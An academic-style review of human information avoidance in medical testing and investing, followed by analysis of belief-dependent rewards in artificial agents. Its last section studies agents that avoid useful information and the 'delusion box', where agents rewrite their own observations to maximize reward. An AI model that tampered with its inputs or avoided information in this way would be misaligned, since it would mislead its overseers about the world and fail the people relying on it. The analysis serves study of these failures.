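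These refusals show that many people decline a result they could have, but they don't show that dread is the cause. Counsellors in at least one American programme of the 1990s warned families about discrimination by insurers and employers as well as about fear and anxiety, so some people may have declined to avoid discrimination. The result may also have been less useful than it seemed. A 1998 article in *Oncology NEWS International* was titled "Few BRCA-1 Carriers Take Recommended Precautions". If someone would not change her medical care whatever the result, the test has little decision value for her, and a small inconvenience is enough to put her off.

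One way to check the emotional account is to look at how people feel once they know. Studies of genetic testing for cancer risk suggest that bad news does little emotional harm. According to a 2003 systematic review, *Psychological outcomes and risk perception after genetic testing and counselling in breast cancer*, carriers do not seem to become significantly more depressed or anxious after learning their result, and non-carriers are significantly relieved. In *Dealing with the unexpected* (2013), only one of 63 people who had obtained BRCA results through a direct-access service reported a negative impact, a male carrier who said that "sometimes ignorance is better".

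However, all these people had chosen to know. If the people who would take bad news hardest decline it, the carriers who choose to know will look resilient, as the emotional account predicts. Alternatively, people may overestimate how bad they would feel. Their expected feelings would still explain their refusals, but the refusals would be mistakes, which the models of Caplin and Leahy and of Kőszegi do not allow for.

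Lerman's group also followed 327 members of such families, some of whom had declined their results. Among people who were highly stressed about cancer, the depression rate in those who declined rose from 26 to 47 per cent within a month. Among similarly stressed people who learned their results, the rate fell in non-carriers and did not change in carriers. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that staying ignorant preserves peace of mind, but they don't refute it, because the people who declined may have become depressed anyway. The review includes the same caution about cause and effect.

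### Huntington's disease

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with Huntington's disease. None had taken the gene test when they joined a study that began in 1999. Examiners checked them for signs of the disease about every nine months, and the participants estimated their own chance of carrying the mutation. Over ten years, about 7 per cent took the test, and only about 5 per cent did so before showing any signs.

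The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and counselling might double the total. The result would probably have affected people's decisions, since those who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not, and much more likely to report major financial changes. Untested people behaved like those who knew they did not carry it, and for most of the decisions studied this was true even of people whose symptoms implied a risk above 90 per cent. Untested people with unmistakable signs of the disease estimated their own risk at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them thought they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

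Oster and colleagues explain these findings with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people adopt comfortable beliefs and a test would take away their freedom to do so. They admit that low testing rates alone would not justify abandoning the standard model, since people are slow to do many things that would benefit them, such as improving their retirement savings. They base their argument instead on the optimism and on people who take the test to confirm what their symptoms already show. In another group of patients, 75 per cent of those who noticed symptoms before being tested went on to take the test.

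The optimism is weaker evidence than it first seemed. A later correction to the paper shows that people with few symptoms estimate their risk about correctly, and that only those with more advanced symptoms are too optimistic. But the model predicts optimistic beliefs at every level of risk, including among people who feel well.

The disease itself may also produce false beliefs. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages brain circuits involved in recognizing one's own impairments. Patients overrate their own abilities but judge other people's accurately. In one study they cite, half of the carriers who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. They also note that the share of Oster's participants who reported no risk was highest among those with the clearest signs. If people were choosing their beliefs,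 that share should never rise with the risk. The correction strengthens this argument, because the remaining optimism is concentrated in the people whose brains are most likely to be affected.

Impaired awareness can't explain why people without the mutation also avoid the test, and they make up about half of those born to one affected parent. It better explains what people who are already ill believe than why healthy people refuse testing.

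People were most likely to take the test when their signs were strongest or had just got worse, which the simplest emotional model has difficulty explaining. The patient whose belief utility is the square root of her chance of being well should refuse an infallible test if that chance is 0.01, because the test would lower her belief utility by 0.09 on average and improve her plan by only 0.003. People who took the test at this stage must have had a different belief-utility curve or another reason. Attention may be one such reason, since the question is hard to ignore once one's hands have started to shake.

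Many people in these families reported paying for the test themselves even though insurance would have covered it, probably to keep the result private. But since a few hundred dollars was enough to keep the result from the insurer, worries about insurance are unlikely to explain why more than nine in ten never took the test.

### Paying not to hear a herpes result

In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) tried to design an experiment that ruled out other reasons for avoiding information. They recruited 194 sexually active people aged 18 to 25, according to Claremont Graduate University (2014), and drew their blood before asking whether they wanted it tested, so nobody could decline the test to avoid the needle. The blood could be tested for herpes simplex type 1, which usually causes cold sores, and type 2, which usually affects the genitals. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2014) reported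 that participants first saw graphic pictures of type 2 infections, to make sure they would not want to have that virus.

According to Golman and colleagues' summary, 5 per cent of the 194 participants (about 10 people) gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had type 1, and 16 per cent (about 31 people) did so for type 2. Everyone who avoided the type 1 result also avoided the type 2 result.

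Comparing refusals for the two viruses is more informative than either percentage alone. Someone who distrusted the laboratory or had little use for $10 would have had the same reason to refuse both results, and procrastination can't explain giving up money on the spot. The extra refusals for type 2 must therefore come from something about that virus. Its result is, if anything, the more useful one, since it can help protect a partner, so an agent like Good's would want it more.

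Fear of the worse disease is the obvious reason to avoid a type 2 result, but the result also carries more stigma and may oblige a person to have an awkward conversation with every future partner. Someone could refuse the test to avoid that obligation without feeling any dread about her health. The experiment therefore shows that people will pay not to know when an outcome is bad enough, but not which of its bad features motivates them.

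Even for the more feared virus, five in six participants did not give up the $10 to avoid knowing their result. For most, then, avoiding the unpleasantness of knowing was worth less than $10, after subtracting whatever use they saw in the result.

### Medical avoidance in general

Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, pooled 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. They estimate that 30 per cent of people (95 per cent confidence interval 27 to 34) avoided medical information or were likely to.

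| Condition | Estimated avoidance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

Avoidance seems to be higher for incurable diseases, as Kőszegi's model would predict. But the ordinary theory predicts the same pattern, because a result is less useful when there is no treatment, so even a small drawback to testing can outweigh the benefit. The intervals are also wide and overlap, and the Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies.

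The Huntington's estimate is far below the rate at which Oster's participants went untested. At least part of this gap probably arises because the pooled figures include people who only said they were likely to avoid information, as well as people who did avoid it. Oster and colleagues note that far more people say they would take a gene test than go on to take one. People may feel less dread when they imagine being offered a test than when they are holding the clinic's letter, but they also don't have to arrange an appointment, so we can't tell from the gap how much of it is due to emotion.

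Across 19 studies, anxious people avoided information only slightly more than calm people, although one might expect a much larger difference if dread explains avoidance. The correlation between anxiety and avoidance was 0.14, so differences in anxiety account for about 2 per cent of the variation in avoidance. The perceived threat of the disease had no correlation with avoidance. The strongest predictors were perceived stigma (0.36), confidence in one's ability to manage one's health (self-efficacy, −0.28), feeling overloaded with information (0.26) and trust in the medical system (−0.25).

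These figures count against a simple version of the emotional account, in which more fear always means more avoidance. They are weaker evidence against the models, which allow for anxious people who seek news, like the patient with belief utility −p(1 − p). In a population with both types, the average correlation would be weak and would vary a lot between studies, and the correlations in the pooled studies ranged from −0.25 to 0.67. That range could also arise if the studies measured different things badly. Offer and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the studies were observational and only 3 per cent were preregistered, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

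Stigma is the strongest predictor of avoidance, though it rests on three studies with 1,782 people, and it is harder to interpret. Fear of being judged is a feeling, but it comes from other people's beliefs about the patient. If nobody else could ever see the test result, that fear would disappear, but belief-based utility in Caplin and Leahy's sense would remain.

People's own explanations suggest that only a minority avoid information out of fear. Golman and colleagues cite a survey by Patrick Sullivan and co-authors of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 per cent never went back for the result, and 23 per cent of these said they were afraid of it. By this measure, fear kept about 4 per cent of the people tested from getting their result. The true share could be larger, since some people may say they were busy rather than admit they were afraid.

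### Investors who look away

Investing is in some respects a cleaner test, because checking an account balance creates no duty to warn anyone and does not affect insurance. Investors check their portfolios less when the stock market is down, which economists call the ostrich effect. Golman and colleagues cite studies by Niklas Karlsson, Loewenstein and Duane Seppi in 2009 and by Nachum Sicherman and co-authors in 2016 as evidence for it. The emotional explanation is that an investor who has heard that prices have fallen avoids checking because seeing her own balance would make the loss more vivid or more certain.

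Checking takes time, though, and an investor without feelings about news would also have to decide when it was worth the trouble. Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, models someone who pays a cost each time she gathers information about a state that keeps changing. Between checks her information goes out of date, so her belief p drifts towards the long-run average π:

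pₜ = e^(−λt) p + (1 − e^(−λt)) π

Here t is the time since the last check and λ measures how quickly the state changes. Barilla proves that the decision maker eventually either stops gathering information or settles into a cycle. In the cycle, each check leaves her with one of two beliefs, and she then waits a fixed time that can depend on which belief she holds.

Suppose a fund is in a good phase 30 per cent of the time, and the gap between an investor's belief and this average halves every month. Suppose also that another check becomes worthwhile when her confidence that the fund is in a good phase falls to 70 per cent or rises to 20 per cent. If her last check left her 90 per cent confident, she checks again after about 18 days. If it left her 10 per cent confident, she waits a month. She therefore looks less often after bad news, even though dread plays no part. But if the fund is in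 a good phase 70 per cent of the time, and the points at which she checks again are 80 and 30 per cent, she looks more often after bad news. Barilla claims only that such distortions can arise in some cases where the assets differ, so the model is a possible explanation of the ostrich effect but does not predict it in general.

Barilla's model can also produce what looks like lasting avoidance. An investor who starts with little information may buy only the safe asset and never find it worthwhile to learn more, while a better-informed investor with the same preferences keeps checking. This avoidance disappears as the fixed cost of gathering information approaches zero, so if people still avoided their balances when a free app made them easy to see, a fixed cost would be a poor explanation.

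One of Sicherman's findings is difficult to explain by optimal attention. Investors were more likely to log in several times over a weekend when the market was up. Markets are closed at weekends, so logins after the first showed them nothing new. An investor who looks only to learn would have no reason to log in again, and the most likely explanation is that investors enjoy looking at their gains. The finding is good evidence that attention to a belief has utility of its own, but it concerns people who look repeatedly at good news. The claim that investors look away after losses out of dread is an inference from it.

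An investor who deliberately avoids information about her investments may not be doing so to spare herself distress. Golman and colleagues suggest that the habit may keep people from selling in a panic. An investor who knows she is prone to panic has a reason to stay ignorant even if she doesn't mind bad news in itself, and that reason involves dynamic inconsistency.

### News that nobody can use

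In the laboratory, experimenters can make information useless, so that people's choices show only whether they like or dislike having it. Researchers usually find that many people want it early. Kirby Nielsen; Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Yesim Orhun and Collin Raymond; and Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann have all reported such experiments. In one experiment, Ganguly and Tasoff let people pay to learn the outcome of a lottery sooner, though they could do nothing with the knowledge. People were more likely to pay when the prize was larger.

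Pierson and Goodman (2014), in *Uncertainty and Denial*, asked 300 people recruited online to imagine being locked in a room for an hour, after which they might gain or lose between $10 and $10,000. On average, participants preferred to learn the outcome at the start of the hour rather than at the end. Their desire to know was stronger when the amount was larger, when the event was more likely, and when it was a loss instead of a gain.

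Pierson and Goodman attribute this to limited mental resources rather than to curiosity or dread. They argue that people want to know whether an event is worth planning for. A person in a locked room can't spend a prize, but she can plan how to spend it, or think about something else if she learns there will be no prize. On this view, nervousness is how the brain prompts people to look for information that usually helps them plan. If Pierson and Goodman are right, locking participants in a room isn't enough to remove the information's decision value, and a preference for early news need not come from belief-based utility.

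Their model also includes a non-emotional form of denial. Someone who neither finds out nor makes plans can forget about the event, which frees her mind for other things. The model therefore predicts that people will be least interested in free information about unlikely events, as Pierson and Goodman found. When the information had a price, interest peaked at intermediate probabilities, as the model also predicted, though the effect was small. All the choices were hypothetical.

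Experiments with electric shocks come closer to real dread. In one by the psychologists Averill and Rosenn, people waiting for a shock could listen either for a warning signal or to music. Some chose the music even though the warning would have let them escape the shock. Listening for a signal takes effort and keeps a person thinking about the shock, so those who chose the music may have been avoiding the vigilance rather than the information. They might still have gladly accepted a single announcement of when the shock would come.

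Pierson and Goodman cite a shock experiment in which people became more likely to choose the warning over the music as the shock got stronger. Their own participants also wanted news more when it might be bad. In the herpes experiment, a worse outcome made people less likely to want the result. This is likely because of how long a person has to live with the answer. Someone who learns that a shock is coming can brace for it and doesn't have to live with that knowledge for long, whereas genital herpes is lifelong. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the wait before the same unpleasant event.

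The experiment that best excludes practical motives is one by David Eil and Justin Rao. As Golman and colleagues describe it, participants took an IQ test or were rated for attractiveness by other participants, and each then received a private hint about how they had done. People whose hints were worse than they had expected were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid to avoid it. The result had no bearing on insurance or on any duty to others, and indifferent people would not have paid, so the experiment is good evidence that some people get utility from beliefs. However, the feeling they avoided was closer to wounded pride than to anticipatory emotion, because the result was about traits they already had and not a future event they could dread.

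### Comfortable beliefs about bad outcomes

People who can't avoid bad news may still persuade themselves that it isn't true. Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested whether anxiety has this effect by showing people visual patterns, some of which could be followed by an electric shock. People were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when they knew a shock might follow it. Because the experimenters created the threat, this is causal evidence that dread can distort what people believe.

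Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, found no such distortion. He asked more than 1,500 people factual questions, such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Each person guessed a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message was equally likely to come from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to estimate the probability that it came from the truthful source.

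Participants thought the true answer was equally likely to lie above or below their guess, so a message saying which side it lay on gave them no evidence about whether the source was truthful. Someone who updates correctly should have rated the message 50 per cent likely to be true, and anyone who rated good news as more credible was letting their wishes affect their judgment. On average, people rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The same method did detect bias elsewhere. People rated news that favoured their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and news that they had done better than they expected on a task 8.5 points more likely.

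Most participants in a separate survey expected the good news to make people happier, so Thaler concludes that getting utility from a belief is not enough to make someone distort it. But his topics were infant mortality, poverty and other people's happiness, so the good news was about strangers, while Engelmann's participants were about to get the shock themselves. Thaler lists a person's own well-being among the factors that may be necessary for such distortion, so the two results are compatible. People did have a personal stake in an experiment by Alexander Peysakhovich and Uma Karmarkar, which Golman and colleagues describe. They offered more for a gamble after learning something that improved its odds, but did not lower their offers after learning something that worsened them.

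Neither experiment lets people refuse information. But if fear can make unwelcome evidence harder to see, a patient may be able to stay hopeful without refusing her test result. Refusals would then be an incomplete measure of how much people mind bad news.

### How far the rival explanations go

Distrust of the test is the rival explanation with the most support in clinical settings. Offer and colleagues found it in 13 studies, and the correlation between trust and avoidance was much stronger in Africa (−0.73) than in North America (−0.20). Distrust lowers the test's decision value. The infallible test improved the patient's plan by 0.15, but one that she believed to be right only six times in ten would improve it by 0.03, which a tiring journey could outweigh. Distrust can't explain why people pay to avoid a result, since a result they consider uninformative should do them no harm.

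Worry about insurance is a plausible reason to avoid gene tests, but it can be ruled out when the result is private. In the pooled data, people with health insurance were slightly less likely to avoid information (−0.13). One would expect the opposite if avoidance came mainly from policyholders who feared losing their cover, though insured people also find it easier to see a doctor, which could lower avoidance.

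The most serious rival explanation for the herpes experiment is that people avoid information to avoid the duties it would bring, and this motive matters in moral life generally. Golman and colleagues discuss research on what economists call moral wiggle room, in which people stay ignorant so that they can act selfishly without feeling that they have done wrong. For example, prosperous people may avoid poor neighbourhoods because what they saw there might oblige them to give. A woman who learned that she carried the Huntington's mutation would have to decide what to tell her children. Avoiding an obligation is hard to tell apart from avoiding a feeling, because guilt is part of what makes the obligation unpleasant.

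Regret is also an emotion, but it is about the decision to find out, not the future illness. A woman might expect to blame herself for ruining ten good years by opening an envelope and learning she would fall ill. Her aversion would then depend on the choice being hers, whereas the dread in Caplin and Leahy's model is the same however she learns the news.

Present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate drawbacks, can explain why a patient who means to go to the clinic keeps putting it off until next month. It fits uncollected HIV results and low testing rates well. It is a poor explanation for paying now to avoid a result, unless the immediate drawback is dread. In that case, present bias magnifies an emotional motive that already exists.

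These explanations predict different responses to changes in how the test is offered:

| Reason for refusing | A change that should lead the person to accept |
|---|---|
| Dread of living with the result | Someone else acts on the result without telling her, or she hears it only when the wait is over |
| Distrust of the test | A second laboratory that she trusts confirms the result |
| Worry about insurers | The test leaves no record of her name |
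| A duty to warn others | The clinic warns them for her |
| Regret at having asked | A coin toss decides whether she hears |
| Present bias | She gets a small reward for hearing the result today |

To separate an aversion to knowing from an objection to the test or its consequences, an experiment could offer the same people different versions of a test, in random order, and ask how much they would pay to avoid each one. Suppose a participant would pay $10 to avoid hearing her herpes result, but nothing to stop a doctor from treating her based on it without telling her. The $10 would then be what she would pay to avoid knowing. If she would pay $10 to avoid both, she objects to the test or its consequences. Ganguly and Tasoff's design, in which the blood is already drawn and the two diseases differ in severity, would need only these extra options, though secret treatment may be hard to arrange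 for some illnesses.

Researchers could not tell from prices alone whether people predict their feelings correctly. They would have to give some people results they had asked not to hear, then compare their moods over the following months with those of people who were not told. This would be indefensible with Huntington's disease, but it might be acceptable with IQ scores if participants agreed in advance that researchers would override their choice one time in ten.

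## Would a designed artificial agent have utility that depends on its beliefs?

People do not choose how bad news will make them feel, but the designers of an artificial agent define its reward and can decide whether its beliefs affect that reward directly. In the standard design they do not, and the agent never expects to do worse by making an observation that carries no penalty. Designers of sensing robots often do reward beliefs, but usually in a way that makes the robot gather more information.

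### The standard design

Engineers usually use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, to model an agent that cannot see everything relevant to its task. At each step the agent takes an action a and earns a reward r(s, a) that depends on the action and a hidden state s. The state may then change, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent gets an observation, such as a sensor reading, that depends on the new state. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ is below 1.

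Since the agent cannot see s, it acts on its belief b, which gives a probability to each state and which it updates by Bayes's rule. As Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, explain, one can then treat the belief itself as the state of a new decision process. The reward in that process is

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a)

and the value of a belief with n steps to go is

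Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) Vₙ₋₁(b′)]

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. The reward is an average with the beliefs as weights, so it is linear in b. Averaging, adding and taking the highest of several options all preserve convexity, so the value is convex in b. Sondik proved in 1971 that for any finite number of steps it also consists of finitely many straight pieces, a result that *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) sets out.

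Suppose a maintenance robot looks after a pump that is either sound or worn, and it assigns probability p to the pump being sound. It must choose between two service schedules, one suited to each condition, and it earns 0.3 if the schedule fits and nothing otherwise. If it chooses without inspecting the pump, its expected value is the larger of 0.3p and 0.3(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a V whose lowest point is 0.15, at p = 0.5.

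Now give the robot a sensor that is right eight times in ten. A reading of "sound" has a chance of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), and after it the robot's probability that the pump is sound is 0.8p divided by that chance. When the robot weights the value of its best schedule by the chance of the reading, the division cancels. A "sound" reading therefore contributes the larger of 0.24p and 0.06(1 − p), and a "worn" reading contributes the larger of 0.06p and 0.24(1 − p). Their sum is the largest of three straight lines:

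0.3(1 − p), 0.24 and 0.3p

The sensor replaces the bottom of the V with a flat line at 0.24. It helps when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, the robot would choose the same schedule whatever the reading. The sensor never lowers the value, as Good's theorem implies.

The look has to be free in Good's sense. In a POMDP, this means that it doesn't change the state, carries no penalty and takes no time. If reading the sensor takes a step and γ is 0.9, the value of looking first falls from 0.24 to 0.216. At p = 0.75, the robot then does better to choose a schedule at once, which is worth 0.225. It declines the look because of the delay, even though its beliefs have no utility of their own.

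### Paying an agent to be certain

This design does not fit tasks in which success means knowing something. Araya-López and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find out where a hidden object is. It can succeed without ever seeing the object, by visiting every other place. If it had wandered to the same spot without keeping track, its position and the object's position would be the same, so a reward that depends only on states and actions cannot identify when the robot has succeeded. Barenboim and Indelman (2022), in *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning*, make the same point about active localization, in which a robot moves around to work out where it is, not to reach a particular place.

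Araya-López and colleagues therefore let the reward be any function of the belief, and called the result a ρPOMDP. Its uses in robotics include mapping and exploration (Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman, 2023, *No Compromise in Solution Quality*). Designers often combine belief-dependent and state-dependent rewards. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (Yotam and Indelman, 2023) adds a belief-dependent reward to a weighted state-dependent one, which might represent the distance to a goal or the effort of moving.

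The commonest belief-dependent reward is negative entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for the pump the reward is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reward is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.278 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and 1 when the robot is certain either way. The function is convex, and Araya-López and colleagues prove that a convex reward for beliefs always gives a convex value function. The robot would therefore give up some other reward to look even if no schedule depended on the answer, as the curious patient did with belief utility p².

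Araya-López and colleagues themselves raise the objection that information is always a means, so a designer who rewards an agent for certainty has failed to say what the certainty is for. They reply that designers sometimes deliberately separate looking for information from using it. Someone who sends a robot to explore or monitor an area may not know what it will find, and so cannot say in advance how it should react.

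Other designers explicitly use belief rewards as a means to better task performance. Eck, Soh and colleagues add a measure of belief quality to the agent's planning objective, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead would otherwise miss more distant rewards. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) lists similar uses where rewards are rare. In these cases the designer cares only about the task, and a better planner would not need the added reward.

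### Paying an agent to be unsure

Reversing the sign of the reward makes the robot avoid information. The table gives its expected total when p is 0.5, a fitting schedule is worth 0.3, and it earns the belief reward once, after any look:

| Reward for the belief | No look | Sensor right eight times in ten | Infallible look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Negative entropy | 0.150 | 0.518 | 1.300 |
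| Entropy | 1.150 | 0.962 | 0.300 |
| √p | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.800 |

Entropy is concave, so a robot rewarded for it refuses both looks. In the last row, the robot's reward uses the patient's square root. This robot refuses the infallible look and accepts the weaker sensor, gaining or losing the same amounts as she did. It doesn't need feelings to behave this way, because its reward has the same shape as her utility.

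Entropy and the square root reward different beliefs, though. Entropy is the same whether the robot leans towards "sound" or equally far towards "worn", so a robot rewarded for entropy does best when it doesn't know. A robot rewarded with √p does best when it believes that the pump is sound, which is closer to hope. Designers have used rewards like entropy. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) gives covert operation and protecting privacy as settings where a designer wants more uncertainty, and *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) discusses trading information against privacy. It is hard to think of a task that would call for √p.

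A reward meant to encourage an agent to gather information can discourage it. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* gives the example of an agent in a museum that must locate a visitor with a given certainty, and earns 1 whenever its highest probability for any location is above a threshold. Suppose there are two rooms, the threshold is 0.8, and the agent already gives one room a probability of 0.85. Using a sensor that is right eight times in ten would raise this to 0.96 with probability 0.71 and lower it to 0.59 with probability 0.29. Looking would reduce the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0.71, so it stops looking. The reward is not convex, because it jumps at the threshold and is flat above it, so an agent just past the threshold can lose reward by looking but can't gain any.

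These agents are dynamically consistent. The belief is the state of an ordinary decision process, so the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. Their rewards depend on beliefs about the present state of the world, whereas the conflict over the patient's operation arose because her mood depended on a future that her later self could still change.

Planning for such agents has been harder than for agents that seek certainty. Many methods for solving ρPOMDPs rely on convexity, which Molloy notes is of limited use when the reward is for uncertainty. An alternative is to prove a limit on how steeply the value changes with the belief. Over an unlimited future, earlier proofs of this kind held only for discount factors below 0.5, which make a reward one step away worth less than half as much as one now. Molloy's proof covers every discount factor below 1, so the difficulty of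 planning is becoming a weaker reason to avoid concave rewards.

### When a belief process has no counterpart in the world

A designer can replace a convex belief reward with rewards that depend only on the world. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) approximates negative entropy by a set of tangent lines, each of which amounts to a bet on the pump. The tangent at p = 0.8 is a bet that gives a reward of 0.678 if the pump is sound and −1.322 if it is worn. At p = 0.8 the bet is worth 0.278 on average, the same as the entropy reward, and at any other belief it is worth less. A robot with enough such bets to choose from at every step would earn almost the same as one with the entropy reward, as long as it did not see the bets' outcomes. Araya-López and colleagues mention a similar method for medical diagnosis, where a designer can reward the system's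 final "best guess" if it is right.

The value of choosing the best bet is always convex in the agent's beliefs, so no set of bets can imitate a concave reward. This means that no reward for pumps and schedules could make a robot refuse a free and infallible look, which the √p reward makes it do. Wei (2024) makes the more general point in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that some decision processes over beliefs have optimal policies that are not optimal for any POMDP.

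A designer could restore the correspondence by putting the robot's whole history of observations into the state. "Worn, and the robot knows it" and "worn, but the robot is unsure" would then be different states with different rewards. Araya-López and colleagues decline to do this because the number of states grows too quickly. Expanding the state this way is the same redescription that protects Good's theorem by counting dread as a cost, and it has the same drawback, since the "world" now includes what the agent knows.

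### Active inference

Active inference is a framework from neuroscience, now also used in robotics, whose agents minimize a quantity called expected free energy. Wei shows that this amounts to maximizing a reward with two parts at each step. The first is higher when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second is the expected information gain, the average distance between what the agent would believe with the next observation and without it.

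An agent with this reward seeks information, even though Wei proves that the reward is concave in the agent's belief. With an infallible sensor, the information gain is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.72 bits when p is 0.8 and 0 when the robot is already certain. The reward is concave because an uncertain agent has more to learn. The agent gets this reward by looking, whereas the robot with the √p reward gets its reward by holding a belief that looking might overturn. A concave reward produces aversion only when it depends on the agent's belief after the signal.

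Active inference agents of this kind also plan as though they would receive no observations while carrying out the plan. With only the ordinary reward, such a planner would assign no value to inspecting the pump, since it would expect to earn 0.15 with or without the result. Wei's main finding is that the information-gain term compensates for this shortcut, bringing the agent's choices closer to those of an ideal planner that accounts for what it will learn. On this account, information gain corrects a defect in planning, and the agent need not value knowledge for its own sake.

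The correction can overvalue information. A planner that intends to read an infallible sensor twice counts a gain of 1 bit for each reading, because its plan ignores what it will learn from the first. Wei warns that the extra term may distract an agent from its task.

### Expected prediction error

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an objective for agents that set their own goals, and applies it to information avoidance. The agent has an estimate V̂(s) of how much future reward it can expect from a state s. At each step it compares this estimate with what happens, and the difference is the prediction error:

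δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Here R is the reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The proposed objective, U, is the expected discounted sum of these errors. When one adds them up, the estimate for each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first estimate:

U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

where V(s) is the true expected reward. Pleasant surprises are therefore all that count. Once the agent can predict a goal perfectly, pursuing it again is worth nothing, and the agent moves on to something it has not yet mastered. An ordinary agent would keep returning to the end of the same maze for as long as it got a reward there.

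If the agent's estimate is too high, U is negative. Gershman argues that the agent will then tend to avoid information that might lower the estimate, and that an agent whose estimate is too low will seek information. Suppose a robot values one job at 0.8 when it is worth 0.5, and values another correctly. The first job has an expected surprise of −0.3 and the second has 0. The robot chooses the second, so it never corrects its overestimate of the first.

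This avoidance concerns the agent's choice of what to pursue, and the formula does not clearly imply that the agent would also avoid news about a goal it is already pursuing. The cancellation requires V̂ to stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the agent acts. With V̂ fixed, maximizing U is the same as maximizing V, so the agent would take any free information that improved its choices.

Gershman also suggests that agents should put off prediction errors that they expect to be negative, but under the formula they gain nothing by doing so. Suppose a prize of 1 arrives in two steps, its true chance is 0.5, the agent's estimates imply a chance of 0.8, and γ is 0.9. The agent's expected discounted errors add up to −0.243 whether it learns the outcome after one step or only when the prize is due. The estimate grows as the prize gets nearer, so a later disappointment is larger, but discounting exactly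 cancels the increase. Putting off bad news would help only if the agent's estimates failed to grow in this way.

Unlike the anxious patient, Gershman's agent must also be mistaken about the value of a goal. It can avoid disappointment only if one part of it has learned that the goal tends to disappoint while another part still overvalues it. An agent that updates correctly expects a prediction error of zero, for the same reason that a patient who updates correctly can't expect a test to reassure her on average.

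Gershman compares the prediction with several findings about people and animals. One is that people at risk of Huntington's disease are optimistic and avoid testing, though this evidence became weaker after the study was corrected. Another comes from a 1974 experiment in which pigeons chose between certain food and food that came half the time. They preferred the gamble if coloured lights signalled early whether food was coming, even though they got half as much. Gershman proposes that pigeons underestimate delayed food, so the light signalling food is a pleasant surprise. The preference appears mainly when the delay is long, which fits his explanation but is not a measure of what the pigeons expect.

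Gershman wants an objective that an agent cannot satisfy by deceiving itself. If the agent made every state seem rewarding, its prediction errors would fall to zero, and if it learned more slowly to keep its errors large, it would earn less. This only partly prevents self-deception, because U also rises when the agent's expectations, V̂, fall. An agent that could hold its expectations low without making worse choices would continually get better outcomes than it expected.

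### Can the agent tamper with its own beliefs?

The simplest argument against a concave belief reward is that it can lead an agent to avoid information that would improve its decisions. The robot with the √p reward chooses its schedule in ignorance, which lowers its owner's payoff by 0.15 on average. Even a small belief reward can have this effect because the agent collects it at every step. If the designer gives √p a weight of only 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the pump never changes, staying ignorant is worth about 0.02 more per step. Over an unlimited future this adds up to 0.207, as much as the emotional part of the patient's problem.

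A second argument concerns every reward for beliefs, including those that make an agent curious. An agent might find that the easiest way to have a good belief is to interfere with how it forms beliefs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a related problem with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. They considered four idealized agents:

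| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A reward signal in its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal, as judged by its observations | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its observations | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

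The reinforcement learner starts using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. The knowledge-seeker has no use for the box because it learns nothing from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents care only about "some inner value" and not about the environment. They present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

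The prediction-seeker replaces its observations of the real world with simpler ones because they are easier to predict, even though the goal of accurate prediction would seem to encourage learning. A reward for certainty can cause a similar problem.

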